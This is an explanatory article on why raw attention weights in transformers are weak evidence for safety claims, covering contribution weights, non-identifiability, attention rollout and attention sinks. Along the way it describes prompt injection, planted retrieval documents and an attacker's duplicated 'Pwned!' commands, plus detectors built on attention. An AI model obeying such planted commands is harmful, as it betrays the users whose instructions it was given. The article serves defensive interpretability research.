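# Why raw attention weights mislead safety claims about AI models

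## Attention weights and the safety claims drawn from them

Attention is the operation that moves information between parts of a text inside a transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token from the ones before it. To do this, it computes attention weights, which are shares between 0 and 1 that set how much each token draws on itself and on each earlier token. Anyone who runs the model can record these weights, and safety researchers often read them as signs that a model disregarded an instruction, made up a detail or relied on a planted document. Other researchers doubt that the weights support such readings. Much of the disagreement depends on what a weight is in the calculation and how strong a claim someone wants to base on it.

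### How one attention head works

Every token in the text has its own vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It begins as a code for the token, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel through which later layers read what earlier layers wrote. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each token separately, so information moves between tokens only in the attention blocks.

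Each attention block contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head processes one token, here called the "current" token, in five steps.

1. **Queries, keys and values.** The head multiplies the current token's vector by a learned matrix, which gives a shorter vector, the query. Two other learned matrices turn the vector of every available token into a key and a value vector. The available tokens are the current one and all earlier ones, because a mask blocks the later ones.
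2. **Scores.** The head takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the query as a list of numbers. The more closely a key lines up with the query, the higher its score.
3. **Softmax.** The head raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If sⱼ is the score of token j, its attention weight is αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₙ exp(sₙ). The weights for one query therefore always sum to 1.
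4. **Weighted sum.** The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds up the products: y = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ.
5. **Writing back.** A last learned matrix brings y back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the current token's vector. The other heads in the layer add theirs independently.

Suppose an attention head gives three tokens scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the weighted sum is about (0.76, 0.58). Real value vectors have many more entries, but the procedure is the same.

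In this example, if the first score falls from 2 to 1, the second token's weight rises from 0.24 to 0.42, although nothing about the second token has changed. This happens because each token's weight is a share that also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token's contribution also depends on its value norm, the geometric length of its value vector. The second token's value vector has length 2 and the first token's has length 1, so at equal weights the second token would add a vector twice as long.

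Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens an attention head moves information from is completely separable from what information it moves. The query and key matrices determine the source tokens, while the value and output matrices determine the information moved. The attention weights show only which tokens the information comes from.

### The appeal of the heat map

An attention heat map shows one head's weights on one text. Each row stands for a current token, each column for a token it may draw on, and the colour of each cell gives the weight. The mask leaves half of the square empty, and every row sums to 1. To get a single figure for a sentence or a document, researchers add up or average the cells in its columns, and they usually combine many heads as well. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) counts 1,024 heads in a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters,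 a small model by current standards.

Attention weights give one number per token, attached to readable words, so they seem to show what the model was using. Few other internal quantities look this easy to interpret. A residual stream vector, for example, has thousands of entries with no obvious meaning. Chuang and colleagues say they work with attention because it offers, more than other model internals do, a "human-meaningful measure" of how much weight the context gets during generation. The name also adds to the impression, because attention in a person implies noticing, and it is easy to forget that here it means a coefficient in a sum. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, observe that analysts often treat a large attention weight as evidence of importance without stating the assumption.

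Attention weights also take little extra computation to obtain. The model has to compute them anyway, so extracting them during generation adds negligible overhead, as *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) points out. Production systems that use fast implementations such as Flash Attention are an exception. These implementations never store the full grid of weights, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that their users must recompute the relevant ones. Even so, testing a component's effect directly takes far more computation, because one has to interfere with the component and run the model again. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, points out that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of components. Testing each of those 1,024 heads once, on a single prompt,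 takes 1,024 further runs.

Attention heat maps often show a bright column at the far left, under the first token of the text, which is frequently just a marker for the beginning. This token is the standard example of an attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention from many later tokens whatever its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a sink's essential property is the mismatch between how much attention it draws and how little it contributes, so high attention alone does not make a sink. When a head puts most of its weight on a sink with a tiny value vector, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream for that query, which is called a no-op. One common explanation of why sinks form is that softmax makes a head's attention weights for each query sum to one, so the head cannot give out less attention in total.

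### Four claims about safety

Four claims recur in the safety literature.

The claim that a model ignored its instructions is made about prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants a command in material the model has to process, such as an email or a web page. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes a "distraction effect", in which certain heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the planted one, and uses it to detect attacks.

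*The model was not using the source document.* This claim concerns cases where a model has the right facts in its input, such as an article it must summarise, but still writes something the input does not support. Chuang and colleagues call this a contextual hallucination. They hypothesise that it is related to how much the model attends to the supplied text compared with the words it has already generated.

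One safety claim is that a particular attention head produces refusals. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, attribute much of that behaviour to a few "safety heads". *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) makes a similar claim more cautiously. It reports that its high-scoring heads are consistently associated with a direction in the model's internal vectors that accompanies refusal, but that this does not establish a complete causal circuit.

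*This passage is suspicious because it draws unusual attention.* Many systems fetch documents from a database or the web and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can slip a false document into the collection. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, defend against this by filtering out retrieved passages that receive an abnormally high share of attention.

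The refusal claim rests on different evidence from the other three. Zhou and colleagues score heads by disabling them, not by reading their attention weights. The survey by Zhang and colleagues wrongly describes this score as a sum of attention weights on refusal-related tokens. A reader who relied on that description would think the weights had been enough to find the heads.

### Descriptive, predictive and causal claims

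Each of the four sentences can be read as at least three kinds of claim. A descriptive claim is about where attention went. A predictive claim is that a failure is more likely than usual when some attention pattern is present. A causal claim is that the pattern causes the failure, so changing the pattern would change the behaviour.

| Everyday wording | Descriptive | Predictive | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
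| The model ignored its instructions | The last token of the prompt gave the instruction little weight | Low weight on the instruction goes with successful attacks | Restoring the weight would make the model follow the instruction |
| It was not using the source document | The answer's tokens gave more weight to each other than to the document | That balance separates unsupported sentences from supported ones | More weight on the document would make the answer more accurate |
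| This head produces refusals | The head gives high weight to harmful words | The head behaves differently on prompts the model refuses | Disabling the head makes the model comply |
| This passage is suspicious | The passage drew a larger share than its neighbours | Passages with such shares are more often planted | The attention on the passage is what steers the answer |

The division is much older than language models. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, sort the work of data science into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which includes causal inference. In one of their examples, an earlier hospital stay may help to predict which patients with heart failure will die, yet nobody would try to save lives by keeping patients out of hospital. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) states that these tasks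 have different targets and standards of validation, and that success at one does not establish success at another.

A descriptive claim needs an accurate record of the weights and a full statement of which layers, heads and current tokens were included, how the analyst averaged them, and over how many prompts. These details matter because "the model attended to the instruction" may be true of the average over all heads but false of most individual heads.

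A predictive claim needs labelled examples of both failures and successes, and a test on cases not used to build the detector. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. A user must still choose the score at which to raise the alarm. A predictive claim doesn't require knowing why the detector works, but an unexplained association may hold only for the kind of text, model or attack tested. The claim is therefore stronger if the detector still works when all three change.

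Causal claims need an intervention, because a detector's AUROC, however high, cannot rule out a common cause. A planted command might draw attention in some heads while it changes the answer through others. The attention shift would then flag every successful attack, but reversing it would stop none of them. Causation could also run in the opposite direction, if a model attends more to its own recent words because it has begun to invent details. Hung and colleagues observe only that stronger attacks go with less attention to the instruction, yet they write that attacks manipulate attention, "causing the model to prioritize the injected instruction". Choudhary and colleagues are more cautious and explicitly decline to treat attention weights as a causal measure of a passage's influence.

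Researchers in this field mostly use two interventions, ablation and activation patching. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average to see what changes. Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of the model with its value from another run, such as a run on a harmless prompt, and measures how far the behaviour shifts toward that of the other run. Ablating a whole head removes its value vectors along with its attention weights, so a change in behaviour shows that the head's output mattered, but not whether its attention pattern did. Testing the pattern itself requires altering the attention weights and confirming that they changed. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) includes this check before testing whether behaviour changed, since a null result might otherwise mean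 only that the intervention failed.

Interventions also rely on assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three behind activation patching: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate a dormant parallel route, and that the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest. The third is a concern in studies of refusal, because a model can become less likely to say "I cannot" without giving a harmful answer.

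In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with associations on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions on the middle rung, and counterfactuals about a particular case at the top. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. Descriptive and predictive claims are both on the lowest rung. Most ablation studies reach the middle rung, since they report an average effect over a set of prompts. An incident report that blames one leaked password on the model's inattention to its instructions makes a counterfactual claim, that the model would not have leaked the password on that prompt if it had paid more attention to the instruction. An average over other prompts cannot show whether this is true. Rerunning that prompt with altered attention weights would,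 but only for that prompt.

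## What the arithmetic of attention allows one to infer

A heat map shows a token's attention weight but not its value vector, which also affects what the token adds to a head's output. Researchers have proposed several measures that use both, and comparing them on small examples shows where interpreting the raw weights alone leads to errors.

### From raw weight to contribution weight

A head's output is the same whether its output matrix multiplies the weighted sum or each value vector before the sum. Let vⱼ now be the value vector of token j after that multiplication. The head's output for one query is then o = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ.

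The simplest measure of a token's part in o is its attention weight, αⱼ. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed the weighted norm instead:

‖αⱼvⱼ‖ = αⱼ‖vⱼ‖

This is the length of the vector the token adds to the sum, so a sink with a tiny value vector scores low.

The weighted norm takes no account of direction. Two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel each other, yet both get high scores. Cunningham and Cirone therefore define the contribution weight, which is the signed fraction of the output that one token supplies:

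cⱼ = ⟨o, αⱼvⱼ⟩ / ‖o‖² = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, vⱼ)

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which measures how far the token's weighted vector extends along the output. The right-hand side splits the fraction into the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if the value vector points the same way as the output, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. Contribution weights sum to 1 over the tokens because the weighted vectors add up to o. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative, and one token's contribution weight can exceed 1 if other tokens cancel part of what it adds.

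The formula also shows that raw weights are enough if every value vector has the same length and the same cosine with the output. In that case, cⱼ is αⱼ times a constant. Both sets of numbers sum to 1, so the constant must be 1 and the two measures are equal.

Real heads do not meet these conditions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured value norms in BERT, a 2018 Google language model used in much of the early research on attention. Within a head, the norm typically varied from 0.78 to 1.22 times its average, and in the most uneven head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Alignment varies more. Cunningham and Cirone found that the cosine between value vector and output in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.012, so a typical value vector is almost at right angles to the output.

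With the first token of each text left out, the raw attention weight accounts for 45% of the variation in contribution weights. Multiplying it by the relative norm raises this to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raises it to 83%. These figures take the contribution weight as the standard, so they show only how far the measures disagree. Removal tests are needed to determine which measure is right. The disagreement is largest for the first token, which in the same model receives 0.708 of the attention on average but has an average contribution weight of 0.142. That second average may hide larger effects, since positive and negative contributions offset each other.

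### One head, three rankings

Suppose a head spreads its attention over a sink and two other tokens, with value vectors of only two entries each.

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weighted vector | Weighted norm | Contribution weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sink | 0.90 | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.45, 0) | 0.45 | −0.74 |
| A | 0.07 | (10, 0) | (0.70, 0) | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| B | 0.03 | (0, 10) | (0, 0.30) | 0.30 | 0.59 |

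The weighted vectors add up to an output of (0.25, 0.30), whose squared length is 0.0625 + 0.09 = 0.1525. The dot product of the output with token A's weighted vector is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. Dividing this by the squared length gives 0.175 / 0.1525, or about 1.15. The same steps give −0.74 for the sink and 0.59 for token B.

The order is sink, A, B by attention weight; A, sink, B by weighted norm; and A, B, sink by contribution weight. The third order depends on keeping the minus sign. Cunningham and Cirone ignore signs when they rank tokens for removal, which on these numbers would give the same order as the weighted norm.

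The sign does show that the sink works against the output. If one sets the sink's value vector to zero and leaves the weights alone, the output becomes (0.70, 0.30) and its length rises from 0.39 to 0.76. If one instead hides the sink from the head, softmax gives the two remaining tokens weights of 0.70 and 0.30, and the output becomes (7, 3), about twenty times as long as the original. So the raw weight of 0.90 is a poor guide to what the sink adds to the output, but it does show how much the sink reduces the other tokens' weights. An analyst who reports "the effect of removing the sink" has to say whether they zeroed its value vector or hid it from the head.

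Contribution weights can also mislead, because they don't measure how much a head writes overall. Shrinking all three value vectors a thousandfold leaves every contribution weight unchanged, although the head now writes almost nothing. Cunningham and Cirone address this with a second version of the measure, which compares each token's weighted vector with the combined output of all the heads in the layer. These numbers sum to 1 over all heads and tokens, so a head that writes little gets a small total.

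A harder problem is that the output's direction may not be the one that matters to later layers. In the example, the second entry of the output comes entirely from token B. If a later layer uses only that entry, B is the only token that affects it, even though B ranks last by both attention weight and weighted norm. All three measures describe how a sum is made up, and none measures an effect on the text the model generates.

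### What the sum-to-one rule does to comparisons

The attention weights for one query sum to 1, so a fall in the weight on an instruction does not necessarily mean that the model has begun to ignore it. A head might, for example, split its attention between a sink, the user's instruction and outside data, such as an email.

| Case | Sink | Instruction | Data | Instruction ÷ data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
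| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| The head goes quieter | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Attention shifts to the data | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The weight on the instruction has halved in both the second and third rows, but the data's weight has risen relative to the instruction's only in the third. A detector that raises an alarm when the instruction's weight drops below 0.07 would treat both rows the same way.

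If each group is a single token, raising the sink's score by only 0.81 is enough to produce the second row, with the scores of the instruction and the data unchanged. The ratio of any two attention weights is αᵢ/αⱼ = exp(sᵢ − sⱼ), which depends only on the scores of those two tokens, so changing the sink's score does not affect the ratio between the instruction and the data. An analyst can also remove the sink's effect by dropping its weight and dividing each remaining weight by their sum. This gives 0.5 for the instruction and 0.5 for the data in both of the first two rows. Cunningham and Cirone rescale the weights this way when they model how sinks affect a head's output.

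Rescaling also discards information about how much the head adds. If the sink takes 0.999 of the attention, the instruction and the data may still split the remainder three to one, but that remainder is a thousandth of the total, and the head may be adding almost nothing. It therefore makes sense to report both the balance between instruction and data and the sink's share. Rescaling also requires knowing which tokens are sinks, and a full stop in the middle of an email can be one.

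Extra text can lower a token's weight in the same way as a sink. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces an output back to the passages in the prompt that caused it, describes an attacker who plants two differently worded commands to print the word "Pwned!". Either command would work alone, and attention may disperse over both. Suppose one command alone would get a weight of 0.40, but with both present each gets 0.20. If their value vectors are the same, the head's output does not change, yet each command now looks half as important. To counter this, *AttnTrace* computes the weights on random subsets of the passages, so that each command often appears without the other. Its proof that dispersion lowers the weights covers only a simplified setting, but the effect follows from the sum-to-one rule whenever several tokens get similar scores.

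### Variance across passages

A filter can search for planted documents by their abnormal share of attention. One natural measure of abnormality is the variance of the shares, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose a system retrieves ten passages. Nine get a weight of 0.01 each, and the tenth, which contains a sink-like token such as a line break, gets 0.10. The mean is 0.019. The nine ordinary passages are each 0.009 below it and the tenth is 0.081 above it, so the variance is (9 × 0.009² + 0.081²) / 10 = 0.000729. The variance would be zero if the ten weights were equal.

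Now suppose the value norm is 1 for the nine ordinary passages and 0.1 for the tenth. The weighted norm is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for each of the nine and 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the tenth, so the variance of the weighted norms is zero. The tenth passage stood out only because of its attention weight, and it contributes no more to the head's output than any of the others.

The opposite error is just as easy to construct. If all ten passages have a weight of 0.01 and the tenth has a value norm of 10, the weights have zero variance and do not distinguish the tenth passage from the others. But its weighted norm is ten times that of any other passage. A filter on raw weights would discard a harmless passage in the first case and keep the dominant one in the second.

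Neither case proves that such filters fail in practice. Planted passages might draw high weights and have ordinary value norms, in which case the raw variance would be enough to detect them. The arithmetic shows only that an unusual share of attention does not by itself establish an unusual contribution, so someone has to check the value vectors or show on labelled examples that the filter works anyway.

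### Different weights, same output

An attention head can often produce exactly the same output from different sets of weights. Take four tokens with value vectors (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 give an output of (1, 1), and so do weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. A heat map of the first set would highlight the first and last tokens, and a heat map of the second would highlight the middle two, but everything later in the model would be computed from the same output either way.

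*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that a head's attention weights are normally not identifiable in long texts, meaning that the head's output does not determine them uniquely. Suppose the text has N tokens and the head's value vectors have d entries before the final matrix. A change in the weights does not affect the output if it leaves each of the d entries of the weighted sum the same, and the changed weights must still sum to 1. That makes d + 1 equations in N unknowns. If N is larger than d + 1, some nonzero change always satisfies them all. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in that direction keeps every weight positive and therefore valid. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) gives a short proof of the same result that starts from equal weights on all tokens.

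For an input of N tokens and value vectors of d entries, the attention weights can change in at least N − d − 1 independent directions without changing the attention head's output. In BERT, d is 64, so at least one such direction is guaranteed once the input reaches 66 tokens, which is a few sentences. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and value vectors of 128 entries, there are at least 9,871.

Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and they call the remainder effective attention. In texts of up to 64 tokens it is identical to raw attention, and the correlation between the two falls as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks sharply at the marker that separates two passages. Effective attention has no such peak, which means the model's output did not depend on the peak. However, effective attention can be negative,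 which makes it awkward to interpret as a share.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) contests how much the theorem shows. It objects that Brunner and colleagues considered only how a head applies attention weights, not how it produces them. A head computes the weights from dot products of queries and keys, which are themselves short vectors, so it cannot produce every table of weights. It may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternatives in the theorem. The paper concludes that attention weights are more identifiable than the original proof suggested, but still not unique.

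Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, accept that raw weights are not unique and look for an adjusted version that is. Their adjusted weights give the same output as the original weights and still sum to 1, and replacing one adjusted set with another changed the predictions. They also claim that the adjusted weights are never negative. This looks wrong, since the adjustment amounts to a least-squares fit of the weights to the entries of the value vectors, and a fit to positive numbers can be negative in places. The rest of their argument does not depend on that claim. It supports a role for attention in explanations, but only once the calculation includes the value vectors.

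Among safety claims, the theorem counts most against the inference that a model would have acted differently if it had attended to the warning. This inference assumes that different weights mean a different output, which is false for some changes in the weights. The weights still affect the output, however. The queries and keys determine them in any given run, and a change that leaves the head's output the same must satisfy all d + 1 equations at once. A change picked at random would almost always alter that output, though perhaps not by enough to alter the answer.

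### Mixing across layers and attention rollout

The column labels on an attention heat map are words from the input. These labels are accurate in the first layer, because each position's vector encodes only its own token and place in the text. By a late layer, every vector also contains information from other positions, so a weight on the "password" column is not a weight on that word alone.

Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT by calculating how sensitive each position's vector is to small changes in each input token. A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the last. At about 30% of positions in the last two layers, some other token had the largest share. Even so, a simple learned transformation could recover 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors. The token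 that labels a column is therefore usually still represented in the vector, but most of the vector's content comes from other tokens.

The causal mask lets information move only from earlier positions to later ones, which matters for prompt injection. If the instruction comes before the data, the data positions can take in information from the instruction, but not the reverse. A late head that gives all its weight to the data may therefore still be using a copy of the instruction that an earlier head placed there. Low attention to the instruction in that head would not be evidence that the model had ignored the instruction.

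Attention rollout is an attempt to trace late-layer weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start by averaging the weights of all heads in a layer into one table, W. To represent the old vector that each position keeps in the residual stream, they mix W in equal parts with a table I in which every position gives all its weight to itself:

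A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout then multiplies the tables of successive layers together, which adds up the contributions of every path from an input token to a position in a later layer. Suppose that in both layers of a small causal model, the second token gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.4 to itself. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix I gives 0.3 and 0.7. The first token's information can reach the second position in the second layer, which contributes 0.3 × 1, or it can arrive in the first layer and stay there, which contributes 0.7 × 0.3. Rollout therefore assigns the first token 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.51 and the second token 0.49.

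Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out each input token in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the final layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a model for judging the sentiment of film reviews, they compared both measures with the model's sensitivity to each token, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

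Rollout has a serious flaw in models with a causal mask, such as those behind today's chatbots. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token in such a model never receives anything through attention, because nothing comes before it. In rollout, any share that reaches the first token therefore stays there. In the two-token example, the second token's own share is 0.7 after one layer, 0.7² after two, and 0.7¹², or 0.014, after twelve. If the first token is a sink with a weight of 0.90, the second token's share after twelve layers is below 0.001. Rollout would then credit nearly everything to a token that may have a tiny value vector.

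Abnar and Zuidema warned of a bias toward the first tokens in such models and suggested correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) reports that rollout produced large artefacts at the last two image patches in a generative model that handled both images and text, which suggests that the distortion does not always fall on the first token. On a question-answering dataset, rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for *AtMan*'s own method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rollout, because Abnar and Zuidema designed it for models without a mask.

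A related problem also affects models without a mask. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) analyses rollout as a product of tables whose rows each sum to 1. The rows of such a product can become nearly identical, so that rollout gives nearly the same profile of input tokens for every position. The effect grew stronger with depth in the models they trained to predict a person's age from blood chemistry. They stress that a common profile can come from the multiplication itself and is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

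The equal mixture of W and I is also only a guess. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of each attention block's output in BERT comes from other tokens. The share would be 97% based on raw weights alone and 49% under rollout's mixture. When the actual lengths of the vectors were counted, including the old vector that each position keeps, the average was 19%, with single cases from about 1% to 61%. This seems to conflict with the 30.6% that Brunner and colleagues found for a position's own token after one layer. Much of the gap probably arises because Brunner and colleagues add up the sensitivities to all other tokens one by one, whereas the 2021 measurement adds the vectors first, which lets them cancel.

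Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, keep the multiplication across layers but replace the attention weights with a measure that also accounts for the value vectors. They split a block's output at each position into one vector per token, and count the position's previous vector as part of its own token's share. A token scores higher the closer its vector is to the whole output, and scores zero if it is too far away. In tests on BERT and two similar models, removing the highest-scoring tokens changed the predictions more than removing those picked by gradient-based methods.

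Cunningham and Cirone object that distance cannot separate tokens that reinforce the output from tokens that oppose it. If we treat the head above as the entire block, the formula gives B all of the credit. The sink scores zero because it points the wrong way, and A scores zero because it overshoots. Multiplying these scores across layers also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which change every token's vector between one attention block and the next.

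## Why models attend to tokens that add little

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head must attend to something even when no token in the text has anything useful to supply. If it spread its attention over ordinary tokens, it would add a blend of their value vectors to the residual stream, which could spoil a prediction that the rest of the model had right. The head can avoid this by putting nearly all its weight on a sink whose value vector is tiny, which makes its output close to zero (a no-op). This account fits many sinks, but others that look the same on a heat map do something quite different.

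### Two tasks that produce the same stripe

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. One requires a head to output nothing at some tokens, and the other requires the model to send the same information to every token. Both tasks produced a sink, which appears on a heat map as a bright vertical stripe.

In the conditional damping task, the model is a single attention head and the input is 32 random vectors. If a vector's dot product with a fixed direction is positive, the head must output zero for it. Otherwise, the head must output a copy of the vector. A head that always outputs zero fails on about half the tokens, so it has to learn when to output zero as well as how. In all the runs, training produced a sink. One token's value norm fell toward zero, and the queries that required a zero output attended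 to that token. In principle, the head could instead have output zero by attending to many tokens whose value vectors cancel.

Fesser and colleagues trained a closely related model with a dedicated first token to check that the sink is what silences the head. Queries that needed no update gave this token 99.3% of their attention, while queries that needed one gave it 1.2%. Its value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. Setting that vector to zero left the model's error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector, with the attention weights unchanged, raised the error to 0.500. The attention on the sink therefore produced almost no update only because the value vector was tiny. Hiding the token from the head raised the error to 0.144, since the queries then had to attend to ordinary tokens.

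Fesser and colleagues also prove that a strong no-op sink must have a short value vector. Suppose that a sink gets at least 1 − ε of the attention from some set of queries, that the head's output for those queries is never longer than δ, and that no value vector is longer than Vmax. The other tokens share at most ε of the attention, so together they add a vector of length εVmax at most. The sink's own part is at least (1 − ε)‖vₛ‖ long, and it cannot be longer than the output plus whatever the other tokens cancel. Therefore:

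‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + εVmax) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and Vmax = 1, the sink's value norm can be at most 0.06 / 0.95, or about 0.063.

The limit loosens quickly as attention becomes less concentrated. Cunningham and Cirone found that Llama-3.1-8B gives the first token 0.708 of its attention on average. With the same δ and Vmax, a sink with exactly that weight could have a value norm of up to 0.43, because the other tokens have enough weight to cancel a fairly long vector. The bound also assumes a small output. A heat map does not show the output's size, so nobody can use the bound to infer a short value vector from a bright stripe alone.

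In the broadcast task, a two-layer model has to find the input vector that lies furthest along a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it at every position. The model again learned to put most of its attention on one token, but that token's value norm was about 5.5, the same as for the other tokens. The vectors that the layer added at different positions were nearly all multiples of a single vector, as expected if they came from one source.

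Fesser and colleagues then used activation patching to find how the message reaches the output. They replaced the source token's value vector with the one from another sequence's source. In the second layer, this swapped the message, and the average change in the output pointed toward the other sequence's message with a cosine of 0.94. In the first layer, the cosine was 0.16. Yet the two layers gave the source token 93% and 97% of their attention, so their heat maps would look nearly identical. The first layer's sink still mattered, because zeroing its value vector raised the error from 0.05 to 4.37, but that vector did not carry the message to the output.

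### Heads that are idle on some text and active on other text

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained a one-layer model on a precursor to the damping task. The task uses sequences of characters in which the next character normally depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character instead repeats the one before that letter or space, so "h" follows "ht".

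In the trained model, the single attention head did the copying and the feed-forward network made the ordinary predictions. Guo and colleagues call the head active at the three trigger characters, where it attended to the preceding character and copied it. They call it dormant everywhere else, where it attended mostly to the start marker, which had the smallest value norm in the text. When they zeroed the head, copying became worse than guessing, but the ordinary predictions got no worse.

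The same switching occurs in Meta's Llama 2, a language model from 2023. One head in layer 16 of the 7-billion-parameter version is active on computer code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attends mostly to the first token. An analyst who looked only at encyclopaedia text might dismiss the head as useless. Averaging its attention over a mixture of code and prose would not help, because the average would describe neither state.

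### Why the sink is usually the first token

The no-op account explains why a head benefits from a token with a tiny value vector, but not why that token is so often the first one in the text or how this pattern develops during training.

Guo and colleagues explain this by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Suppose the feed-forward network already predicts the next character well, so anything the head adds makes the prediction worse. Gradient descent then raises the score of the token that adds the least error, which is one with a small value vector. As this token's attention weight grows, what remains of its value vector affects the output more, so training shrinks the vector further, which in turn leads training to raise the token's score again.

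In a simplified version of their model, with the sink's value vector held small and fixed, the sink's score grows as ½ log t, where t is the training time. The sink's share before normalisation is the exponential of its score, so it grows as the square root of t. Training ten times as long multiplies it by about 3.2. The theory allows some final states with a low sink score, so sinks are not inevitable, but models trained on the task tended to end up with a high one.

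When Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, the same model learned the task without forming a sink. They also cite concurrent work in which language models of up to 1 billion parameters formed no sinks after a similar change. This is good evidence that the sum-to-one rule helps cause sinks.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, explain the choice of the first token by the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector, unmixed with any other. At later positions the head averages several value vectors, which partly cancel. If every value vector has length 1 and a cosine of c with some shared direction, the expected squared length of the output is

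c² + (1 − c²) Σⱼ αⱼ²

The first token has a single weight of 1, so its squared length is 1. For a later token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, with c = 0.5, the squared length is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, which gives a length of about 0.57. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured attention output is also longer at the first position, with an average length of 0.87 compared with 0.59 at position 64. The feed-forward networks then amplify this difference. After two layers, the first position has a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the text is, so later heads can easily pick it out.

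If this account is right, the sink should survive without the special marker that usually begins a text. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker, Llama-3.1-8B lost sinks only in its first two layers, but in Mistral-7B the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 87% to 2%. They attribute the difference to Mistral's training, which used a sliding window. Each token could attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so the first token was often out of reach. They infer that Mistral learned to recognise the marker itself rather than the first position.

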